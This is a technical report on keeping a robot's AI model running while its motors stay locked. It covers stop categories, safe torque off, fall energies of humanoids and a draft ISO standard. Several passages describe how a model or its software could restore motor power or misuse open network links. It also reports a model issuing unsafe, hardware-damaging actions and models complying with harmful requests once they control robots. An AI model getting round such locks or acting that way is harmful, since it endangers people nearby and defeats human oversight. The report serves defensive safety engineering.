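# Locking a Robot's Motors While Its AI Model Keeps Running

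## What is being locked, and why the model stays on

Actuator lockout means disabling a robot's movement so that only a deliberate human act can restore it. Factories have long locked machines before anyone works on them, and for most such jobs the machine's computer can be turned off too. But when a robot runs on a large AI model, engineers often want to keep the model running, with cameras on and instructions coming in, while they look for a fault or try to learn why the robot did something it should not have done. They also want to be certain that its arms and legs cannot move. Motors and computers draw power separately, so in principle a switch can cut power to the motors and leave the computer on. The hard part is making sure that neither the model nor any software it can access can restore power to the motors.

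To make the numbers easier to follow, this report uses an invented humanoid robot as an example. It weighs 70 kg and has 30 joints, a 54 V motor supply, a 1 kWh battery, a speaker and Wi-Fi. Its model sends 50 actions at a time, and the robot carries them out at 50 per second. These figures are illustrative but plausible for a machine of this kind.

### From an instruction to a torque

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's current family of robot models with a household example. A person asks Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and sets it down.

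The request goes first to a reasoning model, which plans, talks and calls tools. In this family, the reasoning model is Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"). It takes text, images, video and audio as input and produces only text (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card, 2026). Developers reach it through an online programming interface, so it normally runs on a server far from the robot. ER 2 can't move the robot by itself. A developer declares the software that can move the robot as a "tool", and ER 2 calls that tool by writing a line of text (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). It can call Google Search or any other function the developer defines in the same way.

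The tool ER 2 calls is usually a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands. The larger VLA model, Gemini Robotics 2, can control a whole humanoid, and a smaller one runs on the robot's own computer. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the smaller model takes in text, images and readings from the robot's joints, and outputs actions as numbers.

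Those numbers go to a motion controller, a faster program that keeps the robot balanced and works out what each joint must do. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage on another humanoid, the Unitree G1, running a Gemini on-device model. The model supplies target joint angles for the arms and hands, but only a walking velocity and a heading for the legs. A separately trained whole-body controller turns both into commands for every joint. The model sends its actions in chunks covering 1.6 seconds and plans again once the robot has carried out each chunk.

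The controller sends movement commands to the drives, which are the power electronics that turn commands into motor current. Each motor has its own drive. Torque is nearly proportional to current, so a motor without current produces no torque of its own, whatever commands the drive receives. Gravity can still turn the joint, so some joints have a brake. Typically, a spring clamps the brake shut and a current holds it open, so it grips without power. A joint without a brake goes slack when the power is cut, and a standing humanoid with slack legs falls.

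*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, sorts these systems into four layers: cloud services and data at the top, then models and planners, then the operating system and message-passing software, and finally sensors, actuators, power supply and low-level wiring. It calls the bottom layer the last line of defence against physical harm. An actuator lockout belongs in that layer because the higher layers only send numbers, and a lock placed there would depend on software that the model may be able to influence. A sound design therefore treats the model computer, the onboard or remote machine that runs the model, as untrusted. It leaves the decision about motor power to a safety controller, which is a separate, simple computer or relay circuit with no other job.

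Stopping the model is a poor way to stop the robot. The example humanoid receives actions in chunks of 50 and uses 50 a second, so if its model crashes just after sending a chunk, the controller may still hold a full second of movement. In that second, a hand moving at an assumed 1 m/s would travel a metre. Even after the chunk runs out, the motion controller may keep powering the leg motors to hold the robot upright.

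### General-purpose models at the controls

Some robots now operate without a VLA model. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose flagship, choose every target for a robot's two grippers. Ordinary software with no learned components rejected impossible targets, planned a path for the joints and executed it at 25 steps per second. In simulation, Astra completed 22.48% of 2,100 trials, a higher average than any of the 40 specialised policies on the same public benchmark. GPT-5.5 completed 0.88% through the same interface, so the ability comes from particular models rather than the software around them. The team halted testing on real arms because Astra repeatedly issued unsafe actions, some of which damaged hardware, though nobody was hurt.

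Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, went further and let a coding agent write and run its own programs to move a real arm. With GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task set-ups, including dice flipping and targeted throwing, although each set-up had only five or ten trials. The robot controller runs independently of the model's reasoning, and each arm works through its commands in order while the agent thinks about something else. Anyone planning a lock can therefore infer little from a quiet model about whether the arm has finished moving.

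These models are improving by the month. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of nine general-purpose models on one two-armed robot. The best earned 45% to 48% of the available marks, mostly for partial progress, and scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The improvement is hard to dispute, but the exact rate deserves some caution because the data cover only four months and an instance of GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine models, graded the trials.

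Two models can also share control of a robot. In one set of trials in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a VLA model supplied 85.6% of the control steps and Astra generated or corrected the rest. Blocking commands from only one of them would have left the other able to move the arm. Software checks between the model and the motors do not lock the arm either. Leet and colleagues clipped every command to the arm's limits and capped how far it could travel in one action, which reduces the damage a bad command can do but still lets the arm move. Zhou, Hou and colleagues, whose controller rejected commands that broke joint limits, warn in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) that such checks do not guarantee collision-free motion.

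### How a robot stops

The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, which differ in what happens to motor power. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three, according to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. Universal Robots' *Glossary* gives the example of an arm that exceeds a safety limit or develops a fault in its safety electronics. Each joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path as it stops. The standard calls this an "uncontrolled" stop, meaning only that the motors have no power to help with the braking.

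A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the machine down, then cuts their power. The ABB robot controller documented in *Protective stop and emergency stop* does this when its automatic-stop input trips, for instance because a sensor has detected a person. By default, the motors bring the arm to rest and the drives lose power after about one second.

In a category 2 stop, the machine comes to a controlled halt and the motors keep their power, as Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* confirms for its own arms. For example, a robot may hold its position while an operator switches it between operating modes. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's reference page, restricts category 2 to that kind of use and rules it out as a response to danger. A humanoid that stands still and balances is in much the same condition as a machine after a category 2 stop, since it looks at rest but every leg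 motor has power.

All three categories describe how movement ends, but they don't cover what keeps it from starting again. A lock differs from a stop in that it also prevents a restart. Everyday terms for halting a robot often don't make this difference clear, so it helps to specify for each term what still has power and who can undo the halt.

| Measure | What happens | What still has power | Who can undo it |
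|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Software stops issuing movement commands | Everything, including the motors | The model, or any program that can send commands |
| Protective stop | A safety function, such as a scanner or a joint limit, halts the robot | Computers and sensors; the motors too after a category 2 stop | An operator, or the safety function itself once the cause clears, depending on the set-up |
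| Emergency stop | A person presses a button, and motor power goes at once or after braking | Computers, sensors and usually the radio links | Anyone who resets the button and then gives a start command |
| Actuator lockout | Motor power goes off and stays off | The model computer, the sensors and any links left open | Only a person, by an act outside the model's reach |
| Energy isolation | A physical break in the energy supply, which a lock holds open | Nothing beyond the break | The person with the key |
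| Safe mode | An actuator lockout, with every communication channel closed except those on a list | The model computer and the listed channels | Only a person, through a set release procedure |
| Full shutdown | Motors and computers all go off | Nothing on the robot, though the battery keeps its charge and a remote model keeps running | Whoever can switch the robot on |

Of the measures, the pause is the easiest to mistake for a stronger one. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes work by itself once the area is clear. Parada calls this a "safe stop" and relates it to the standards for robots that work beside people. It may well prevent accidents, but it is a pause in the table's terms because the model both starts and ends it. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind itself described the same feature in earlier Gemini Robotics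 models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and in the model card for ER 2 it tells users to keep the model out of safety-critical work.

An emergency stop comes closer because it takes power from the motors, but it is designed to be easy to use, so anyone nearby can press or reset the button. Resetting it should not make the robot move without a separate start command. If the model's computer can issue that command, however, a colleague who resets the button while tidying up makes it possible for the model to move the robot again.

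Energy isolation is the strictest form of actuator lockout, and it is what "lockout" usually means in workplace-safety rules. It is appropriate when someone has to put their hands into the mechanism. In the wider sense, actuator lockout also includes other methods, such as safe torque off, a drive function that blocks the torque-producing current without relying on the drive's ordinary software.

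### Reasons to leave the model running

The most common reason to lock the motors but keep the model running is to find faults. When a robot puts a gripper in the wrong place, the error may lie in the camera, the model, the conversion into joint commands or the arm, and an engineer can seldom tell which by watching the failure. Zhang and colleagues had full records of Astra's failed attempts and still could not separate missing physical knowledge from limits of perception or of the interface. With the motors locked and the model running, an engineer can hold a bottle in front of the camera and compare the target the model outputs with the bottle's measured position. The test takes minutes, and a wrong target does no damage because the arm can't move.

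Updates are a second, increasingly important reason to keep the model running while the motors are locked. Chen and colleagues adapted their humanoid through a service that accepts training examples and returns a new version of the model. Users of the service see neither the model's internal parameters nor the training process, and each submission retrains the base model from the start. Because users can't inspect an update to see what changed, they have to run it, and running it first on a robot that cannot move takes little effort and prevents the robot from causing harm by moving. A written test in chat would miss too much. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) found in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* that models which refused 73% of harmful requests in text refused only 18% to 25% once they controlled a simulated robot.

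The strongest reason to keep the model on is to preserve evidence after an incident, because some of it exists only while the system is running. A model of this kind acts on its context, meaning the instructions, images and tool results it has received so far. In the set-up that Zhang and colleagues built, text stays in the context for the whole session, but only camera images from the two most recent turns are kept, and a placeholder replaces older ones. Each movement command also includes a short generated note giving a reason for the motion. The note can give investigators a lead but does not prove what caused the movement. The image that preceded a bad command may be the best evidence. Cutting the computer's power could destroy anything the software had not yet written to disk, but letting the model continue could also destroy evidence, since two more turns would remove that image. After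 an incident, "leaving the model on" should therefore mean pausing it and copying its context before anyone asks it a question.

### When to switch everything off

Full shutdown is simpler than an actuator lockout. A robot with no power to its computer cannot send a message, speak to a bystander or exploit a mistake in the lock's wiring. A lockout depends on the motor supply being separate from the computer's and beyond the computer's control, and somebody has to check this for each type of robot. It also leaves the battery live. If the computer and sensors of the illustrative humanoid draw 100 W, again an assumed figure, its 1 kWh battery will keep them running for about ten hours, and someone has to look after the energised machine for all that time.

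Switching the whole robot off is clearly better in several situations. If there is smoke, water or a damaged battery pack, debugging has to wait. Some robots power the motors and computer through a single switch, so nobody can cut one without the other. An intruder may be acting through the robot's network connection, and the people on site may be unable to close it. Quite often, keeping the model running provides no extra information, because the logs are complete and an engineer can replay them to a copy of the model on a bench with no robot attached. This is probably more common than enthusiasts for live debugging would admit. A reasonable default is to switch off unless someone can name what they need the running model for.

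Even then, shutting down the robot does not stop a reasoning model on a remote server, which may still hold open connections to other tools. A shutdown also doesn't lock the motors. If the robot starts them as part of its normal boot sequence, anyone who presses the power button restarts both the model and the motors. Where that matters, the shutdown needs energy isolation as well.

### Where "safe mode" comes from

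The phrase comes from spaceflight. When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it stops everything it does not need for survival. It typically switches off its instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits, with its radio on, for engineers on the ground to work out what went wrong. The radio must keep working because the engineers have no other way to reach the spacecraft. This arrangement assumes that the engineers are trustworthy and that the fault is on board.

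A robot with a suspect model is only partly like a spacecraft that responds to a fault by cutting back activity and keeping communication wide open. In both cases the operators are trustworthy and the trouble may be on board, but the robot's trouble may lie in the component that uses the communication links, whereas a faulty thruster cannot send messages. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) points out that the coding agents that now drive robot arms have the same access to the web, the file system and the desktop that they use for office work. Copying the spacecraft's response exactly would take away the arm but leave the model with all of that access.

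Safe mode therefore has to restrict the robot's communication links as well as lock its motors. If the example humanoid's model runs on board, the only open channel might be a cable to a test computer with no network connection, with the Wi-Fi off and the speaker silent unless the test requires speech. Safe mode differs from a safe state, in which the robot can't harm anyone nearby, including by falling. A humanoid leaning against a shelf in safe mode is not in a safe state, because it could still fall on someone.

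A robot that relies on a remote model such as ER 2 is harder to isolate, because cutting its Wi-Fi also cuts off the model the engineers want to study. They have to keep one route open to the model's server and close the others. They also have to remove any tools the developer declared that the test does not need, including web search.

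## Choosing what to lock and in what posture

Cutting power to a robot's motors leaves several hazards in place, and it creates a new one if the robot needs its motors to balance, because it will fall over. An engineer first has to work out which parts of the robot can hurt someone and what position it should be in when the motors lose power.

The list of parts to lock has to include more than the motors. A drill in the robot's hand may have its own battery and keep spinning after the arm stops. An air cylinder can move as long as it is under pressure. Gravity will pull a raised arm down unless a motor, brake or prop holds it up. Few robots have every item in the table below, but an inspector should look for each one.

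| Part | How it can do harm | What makes it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Joints and wheels | Motors drive them into someone; without current, a slope or a shove can still turn them | Cut motor power, then add a brake, chock or support |
| Grippers | The jaws close on a hand, or open when power goes and drop the load | Take the object away first, then cut power |
| Attached tools | A tool with its own battery or supply keeps running | Unplug the tool or take it off |
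| Heaters | The surface stays hot after its power goes | Cut the supply and wait for it to cool |
| Lasers | The beam can injure an eye at a distance while the robot is still | Cut the laser's own supply and cover the opening |
| Stored pressure | Air or hydraulic fluid moves a cylinder with every motor off | Prop the limb, close the supply, then vent the line |
| Springs | A spring that carries part of a limb's weight can throw the limb upwards | Move the limb to where the spring is slack, or block it |
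| Raised limbs | They drop when the motors stop holding them | Lower them or prop them up |
| The robot's own height | The whole body falls | Sit it, lay it down or support it |
| Capacitors in the drives | They hold charge after the supply goes | Wait, then measure the voltage |
| Battery | A damaged or short-circuited pack can catch fire | Inspect it, or remove it and run the computer from a bench supply |

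### Which energy to deal with first

A rough energy figure for each item helps to prioritise the work. The 70 kg example humanoid has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor when it stands and 0.15 m when it lies flat, so a fall releases 70 × 9.81 × 0.75, or about 515 J. A 4 kg arm that drops 0.3 m releases about 12 J. The capacitors, 5 mF in total at 54 V, hold ½ × 0.005 × 54², or about 7 J. The 1 kWh battery holds 3.6 MJ, about 7,000 times as much as the fall releases.

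The battery has by far the most energy, but the fall and the dropping arm are more urgent because their energy is released when the motors are cut. The battery keeps its energy unless something damages or short-circuits the pack, and the model's computer may need it anyway. Someone has to lower or support the robot before the cut, since nobody can do it safely during the fall.

The capacitors can drain only after motor power is cut, because the supply keeps charging them until then. If a drive could still use all seven joules stored in them, it could lift the 4 kg arm by nearly 19 cm, which could trap a finger. The order of work is therefore to empty the grippers and switch off the tools, lower the body and arms, cut motor power, vent any pressure, and let the capacitors drain. Only then should anyone reach into the mechanism, and that job still requires energy isolation.

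### Why a balancing robot falls

A standing humanoid is a tall mass on small feet. It always leans slightly, and its ankle motors push back. At a lean of 2°, gravity tips the example robot with a torque of about 22 N·m, which the ankles have to match. Without the motors, the lean grows, and the torque grows with it. If the legs stayed straight, the robot would go from 2° to 30° in about a second. Slack knees also fold, so a real fall may start sooner.

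The example robot is close to the average for its kind. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) report that a study group at the IEEE, an engineering society, collected data on more than 160 humanoid models. Their average height was 163 cm and their average weight was 66 kg. If a robot of that height toppled like a plank, its head would hit the floor at nearly 7 m/s, and it could land anywhere within about 1.6 m of its feet. Prather and Keller warn that a failed humanoid could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

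So far, concern about falls is based more on physics than on accident records. Manufacturers say they know of no one killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. But few humanoids have worked close to people, and some now weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kg).

Falls also contradict an assumption behind most machine-safety standards, that a machine without power is harmless. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The Siemens team built a work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid to find where the assumption fails. A light curtain and an emergency-stop button fed a safety-rated controller, which sent its stop command to the robot by radio. In a comparable Siemens system, the parts that detect a problem and decide to stop would together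 fail dangerously about once in 170 million hours. The team could not give a figure for the robot's own response, because the G1's onboard computer is not safety-rated hardware and nobody has established a failure rate for its balancing software.

The stop command in that cell has the G1 stand still and keep its balance. This makes sense when someone steps through a light curtain, since a falling robot could be more dangerous than a standing one. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the command to a category 1 stop, but it is closer to category 2 while the motors stay on. It can't serve as a lockout, which requires a posture the robot can hold without motor power.

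### Sitting or kneeling first

The simplest solution is to have the robot sit, kneel or lie down before the power is cut. A robot lying flat cannot fall. Kneeling makes a fall less severe, but the example robot can still release about 206 J if it topples while kneeling with its centre of mass at 0.45 m. A kneeling robot therefore needs something to lean on or a clear space around it.

To sit down, the robot needs its motors and control software, but that software may be the reason for the lockout. It is better to have the safety controller start a fixed sitting routine that runs on hardware the model can't reach, with the model's commands blocked. Until the robot is down and its motors are off, people should still stay far enough away that it can't fall on them.

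An earlier version of Digit, the humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, relied on a safety controller outside the robot and fell if it lost contact with that controller, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also takes effect if Digit loses communication. The onboard controller meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Performance levels grade how rarely a safety function fails dangerously, from a to e, with e the best. They do not measure how often the robot stays upright. A category 1 stop prevents a fall only if the robot ends in a posture it can hold without its motors, so an inspector should ask to see what happens in the minute after the stop.

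The newest model, Digit 5, goes further by sitting down when people come close. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it can stop or sit to avoid a collision, whereas earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). Getting down early is important because the robot weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. A 0.75 m drop in its centre of mass would release about 950 J, almost twice the figure for the example robot.

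Little independent evidence supports Agility's claims about Digit 5. Tech Briefs (2025) reported that Agility's chief product officer, Melonee Wise, told a trade-show audience that year that "zero" humanoids could safely share a space with people. The company now presents Digit 5 as the robot that changes this, but early customers will not get it until the first half of 2027, and techAU says its CE mark, which it needs for sale in the EU, is expected but not yet obtained. Agility is also joining an inspection lab run by NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for Digit 5's human-detection system. According to CyberGuy's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system*, the lab helps companies prepare for certification by outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions. This preparation is sensible, but it does not show that Digit 5 would pass. For now, buyers have only Agility's word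 and a video as evidence that Digit 5 sits when it should, and neither establishes that the robot would stay seated safely with its motors off.

### Hoists, brakes and controlled collapses

An overhead hoist or a cradle works regardless of what the robot's software does, so it is the better choice when the controller itself may be unreliable. The strap must be taut before the power is cut. If the example robot drops 20 cm before a slack strap catches it, and the strap stretches another 5 cm while stopping it, the average force on the strap is about 3,400 N. That is five times the robot's weight and well beyond the rated load of a 100 kg hoist. A suspended robot can still fall if the hoist fails, so for a long test it is better to lower the robot onto a seat and leave the strap on to keep it upright.

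Joint brakes are very useful for holding up an arm, but a standing humanoid with braked legs still needs a cradle or a strap. The brakes stop its legs from folding, but they can't correct a lean, so the robot can topple with every joint clamped. If its feet are 20 cm long and its centre of mass is above the middle of them, a tilt of a little over 6° carries that mass past the toes. Tipping the robot that far takes only about 4 J, and a steady push of around 50 N at shoulder height would do it. The fall then releases more than 500 J.

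When a robot can't sit and has no hoist, the remaining option is to make its collapse slower and more compact. If the leg motors resist as the joints fold, and the robot takes two seconds to go down, the motors have to absorb an average of about 260 W. The body also lands close to its feet instead of toppling across the room. The German company Neura Robotics says it designed its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1, to fail in roughly this way. Founder David Reger told the Wall Street Journal that the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Reger was describing his own product, and his description came without test figures. Anyone planning to rely on the design should ask for measurements of how far the robot's parts travel and how hard they land, including with one knee motor dead, because Reger used a failed knee as his example.

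Researchers have more data on stopping a moving humanoid, mostly from simulation. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trained a controller to bring a simulated G1 to a stable stand, together with software that estimates whether a stop is still possible. The controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting points, all drawn from movements outside its training data. During a fast run or a jump, forcing an upright stop can be worse than a controlled fall, according to the paper.

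*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes running similar software on a real G1. Ding and colleagues note that this approach produces a probability rather than a guarantee that a certifier could accept. A planned lockout should be easier than these trials because the robot can start from a standstill on a flat floor. After an incident, it may be halfway through a step or leaning on a shelf. In that case, a support has to be placed under it before motor power is cut, with people kept out of its reach.

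For planned work on a humanoid, these methods together suggest attaching a taut strap, lowering the robot onto a seat or into a cradle, propping its arms, and then cutting the power. A controlled collapse shouldn't be the plan, but it is a reasonable backup if something goes wrong along the way.

### A standard still in draft

No finished international standard covers this problem specifically. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The scope includes two-legged robots, four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it doesn't cover a humanoid in a home or shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and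 direction of travel a human operator fully controls. Part 1 covers the robot, and a later Part 2 will cover how companies install and use it.

ISO's latest listing puts the document at stage 30.20, meaning consultation on a committee draft has begun. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* also reported in September 2026 that it was in committee review and that 89 member countries had yet to vote. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin, who leads standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body, gave May 2028 as the target for publication and said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the document. The requirements can change before then, so anyone who cites the draft in a purchase contract or test plan should check its current stage and name the version.

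The IEEE study group had already identified balance as the main obstacle, which Prather and Keller call the "critical bottleneck." They point out that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without active balancing. They propose that ASTM, a standards body, lead on test methods, the IEEE on performance measures, and ISO on safety limits. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather, the group's leader, adds that standards should also cover how a robot behaves once it starts to lose its balance. Testers could then use the same measurements to compare how two robots collapse in a lockout.

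The group's report is a plan for writing standards, so nobody can certify a robot against it. When it appeared in September 2025, Prather expected the standards to take another 18 to 36 months (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). Until they arrive, the test team must find out for themselves how their robot behaves without power. A simple first test is to put the robot in its intended parking posture with a slack safety strap, clear the area, cut the motors and film what happens. The strap should leave only a few centimetres of drop, for the reason given above. The team should repeat the test with the heaviest tool fitted and with the battery removed, since both change the robot's centre of mass.

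### Locking only part of the robot

Some tests need movement in only part of the robot. For example, an engineer who wants to see a model pick up a bottle needs a working arm but not working legs. A partial lockout removes power from some joints and leaves it on for others. Each group of joints needs its own power circuit or safe torque off input, and the person in charge has to treat everything within reach of the live joints as if there were no lockout.

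Locking the legs and leaving the arms free is the most useful setup for testing how a model handles objects. The robot can't walk, so a barrier around its reach keeps people away from the arms. The barrier also has to stop thrown objects, because a robot with a free gripper can hurt someone well outside its reach. Jia and colleagues tested a coding agent that learned to throw at a target with a single arm.

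Free arms can also tip a robot whose legs are locked. If both of the example robot's 4 kg arms reach forward, moving their mass half a metre, its overall centre of mass shifts nearly 6 cm. If they also hold a 3 kg object 70 cm in front of the body, the shift is more than 8 cm. The toes are only 10 cm ahead of the middle of the assumed foot, so a quick movement could use up the remaining margin. For this kind of test, a humanoid belongs in a cradle that holds its pelvis, even if its legs have excellent brakes.

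The reverse arrangement, with the arms locked and the legs live, allows tests of walking and balance. It removes the danger from the grippers but not the risk of a fall, which may even increase if the balance controller normally uses the arms as counterweights. An overhead strap that follows the robot is the obvious precaution.

In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility says that a humanoid meeting someone in an aisle should recognise the person and power off parts of itself as a normal safety response. If power returns automatically once the person has gone, this is only a protective stop, though the same wiring might also work for a lockout.

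Engineers can also leave all the joints live and limit their speed and force. This permits the widest range of tests and is sometimes the only way to reproduce a fault that appears when the arms and legs move together. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, the technology chief of FORT Robotics, argues that robots should respond to risk by slowing down, changing route or pausing, and that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may make matters worse. FORT sells safety equipment for this purpose, including the pendant that lets a person halt Digit 5. Bivans is right about the risk of a fall, and graded responses make sense for a robot at work. But limits on speed and force, like software checks on the model's commands, don't amount to an actuator lockout.

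The limits also reduce some hazards more than others. If the 4 kg arm moves at 0.25 m/s instead of 1 m/s, it has one-sixteenth of the kinetic energy, so a blow from it does much less damage. It can still crush a hand against a table, because the clamping force depends on motor torque, not speed. On a humanoid, gravity sets how fast the body tips, so a leg that is too slow to take a recovery step can cause the fall that the limit was supposed to prevent. Speed and force limits therefore suit arms on a stable base much better than legs. The safety controller or the drives have to enforce them, not the model computer.

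### What to do with each type of robot

Fixed arms are the easiest to lock because the floor already holds them up. Wheeled robots are usually the next easiest, although a long arm with a heavy load can tip a light base, and wheels roll on a slope. Dexmate, a California company, puts its robots' batteries and electronics in the wheeled base, and its co-founder told the Wall Street Journal that the result "will not fall", which may be true on a level floor. Quadrupeds need less support than humanoids because they can lie on their bellies. But if a 30 kg quadruped collapses from a stand and its body drops 0.3 m, it releases about 88 J, enough to injure a hand underneath.

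| Robot | Before cutting motor power | What holds it afterwards | What can still go wrong | Partial lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Empty the gripper; fold the arm low or rest it on a stand | Joint brakes or the stand | A joint with a weak brake or none sags; a tool with its own supply keeps running | Lock the tool and let the arm move slowly, with people outside its reach |
| Wheeled base with arms | Park on level ground; lower the arms and any lift | Wheel brakes or chocks | The base rolls on a slope or tips under a raised load; a self-balancing base falls over | Lock the wheels and free the arms, after checking that the arms can't tip the base |
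| Quadruped | Lay it on its belly, away from edges and stairs | The floor | Folding legs pinch fingers; the robot slides on a ramp | Lock the legs and free a back-mounted arm, with the body on the floor |
| Humanoid | Attach a taut strap; sit or lower the robot into a cradle; prop the arms | The cradle or seat, with the strap as a backup | It topples from a kneel or from braked legs; an unpropped arm drops | Lock the legs and free the arms only when a cradle holds the pelvis |

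## Removing power from the motors

Once the robot is resting on something that will hold it, someone can cut power to the motors. The example humanoid's 1 kWh battery feeds two branches. One powers the model computer, the cameras, the Wi-Fi and the safety controller through a voltage converter, and the other carries 54 V to the 30 drives. A lock can act at any point between the model and the joints, but locks in hardware that a person can see and touch are generally harder to undo than locks in software. The table lists the usual methods from weakest to strongest.

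| Method | What it blocks | What defeats it | Can the model stay on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software disable command | Movement, as long as the drive obeys | Any program that can send the enable command; a lost message; sometimes a reboot | Yes |
| Safe torque off (STO) | The switching signals that produce torque | Faulty wiring at the inputs; an automatic restart; gravity | Yes |
| Contactors in the motor supply | Current from the battery to the drives | Welded contacts; a path around them; software that can close them; gravity | Yes, if the computer has its own branch |
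| Pulled connector or battery disconnect | All current past the gap | Someone reconnecting it; a second battery or a charger; gravity | Yes, if the gap is in the motor branch or the computer has another supply |
| Mechanical pins | Movement of the pinned joints, including under gravity | A missing or undersized pin; any joint without one | Yes |
| Removal of the limb or tool | Anything the robot could do with that part | Someone refitting it; a tool with its own battery | Yes, but without that part's sensor readings |

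### Software commands

The servo_off command removes torque from every joint of a Doosan arm, so a person can push the arm into position by hand. Doosan Robotics' *servo_off (Manual Mode)* recommends it for inspection and as part of a maintenance procedure. The arm then ignores motion commands until someone restores servo power from the handheld control panel or through the controller's interface. If the computer running the model can reach that interface, the model may be able to restore power too.

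On small robots, the command is often a message to each servo. BB's *How to Implement Safety Callbacks*, a guide for developers who use the BB robot software, shows a routine that turns off the torque by writing a zero to one memory address in the servo. On servos of this type, writing a one to the same address turns the torque back on. The routine opens a new connection to the hardware because the program that normally controls the servo may have crashed, and it has five seconds to finish. If it fails, the robot enters an error state and a person has to intervene. The method still requires the computer, the cable and the servo to work when something has probably already gone wrong.

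A disabled motor can look exactly like a locked one. Kollmorgen's *STO (Safe Torque Off)*, which documents a present-day servo drive, tabulates what the motor does for each combination of inputs. When the ordinary enable signal is off but the safety inputs are live, the motor has no torque, but one ordinary command would be enough to start it, and Kollmorgen does not count this as a safe state.

### How safe torque off works

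A drive turns a motor by switching a set of power transistors, usually six, on and off thousands of times a second. The switching pattern creates a rotating magnetic field in the motor, and the rotor follows it. Safe Torque Off (STO) blocks the switching signals before they reach the transistors. The drive's processor may keep calculating the pattern, but the field can't rotate without those signals.

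In the Kollmorgen drive, the sequence runs as follows:

1. While the motor is allowed to run, the safety controller holds two separate inputs, A and B, at 24 V.
2. To remove torque, the controller drops both inputs to zero. Either one would be enough, so a broken wire also stops the motor.
3. Less than 10 ms later, the drive stops supplying the motor, which coasts.
4. The drive compares the two inputs. If they disagree for more than 100 ms, it reports a fault, and the motor stays off until someone has checked the wiring and cleared the fault.

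The comparison matters because the stop can still work when one input has failed. If a worn cable lets input A touch a 24 V wire, A stays at 24 V when the controller drops both inputs, but B falls to zero and the motor loses its torque. Without the comparison, nobody would know that A had failed, and a similar fault on B would later leave the motor live. The drive can detect the first fault only when the inputs change, so a robot that goes months without a lockout may have an undetected fault. Feeding both inputs from a single wire defeats the comparison, because the inputs then always match, even when a short circuit holds both at 24 V.

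Other manufacturers quote similar times. Yaskawa gives less than 1 ms for one of its drives, and ABB gives 2 ms as typical and 25 ms as the maximum. ABB's drive waits 200 ms before it treats a mismatch as a fault. A robot hand moving at 1 m/s travels 2.5 cm in 25 ms, so the drive's delay seldom accounts for much of the stopping distance.

The rest of the chain can take much longer. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025), which covers the arm for the company's four-legged robot Spot, allows up to 200 ms for the stop to take effect. At the arm's top speed setting of 0.75 m/s, its gripper would travel 15 cm in that time. The motors then go slack and the arm collapses. Boston Dynamics tells operators to leave at least 1.2 m in front of and behind the robot and 2 m to each side.

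### The limits of safe torque off

STO leaves the drive electrically live. Schneider Electric warns that the supply voltage and the voltage on the internal capacitors of its drives are still present after STO acts. Anyone who opens the drive or works on its cables could touch a live part. STO also doesn't hold a load, so Kollmorgen tells installers to add a mechanical block, such as a brake, wherever a load could fall.

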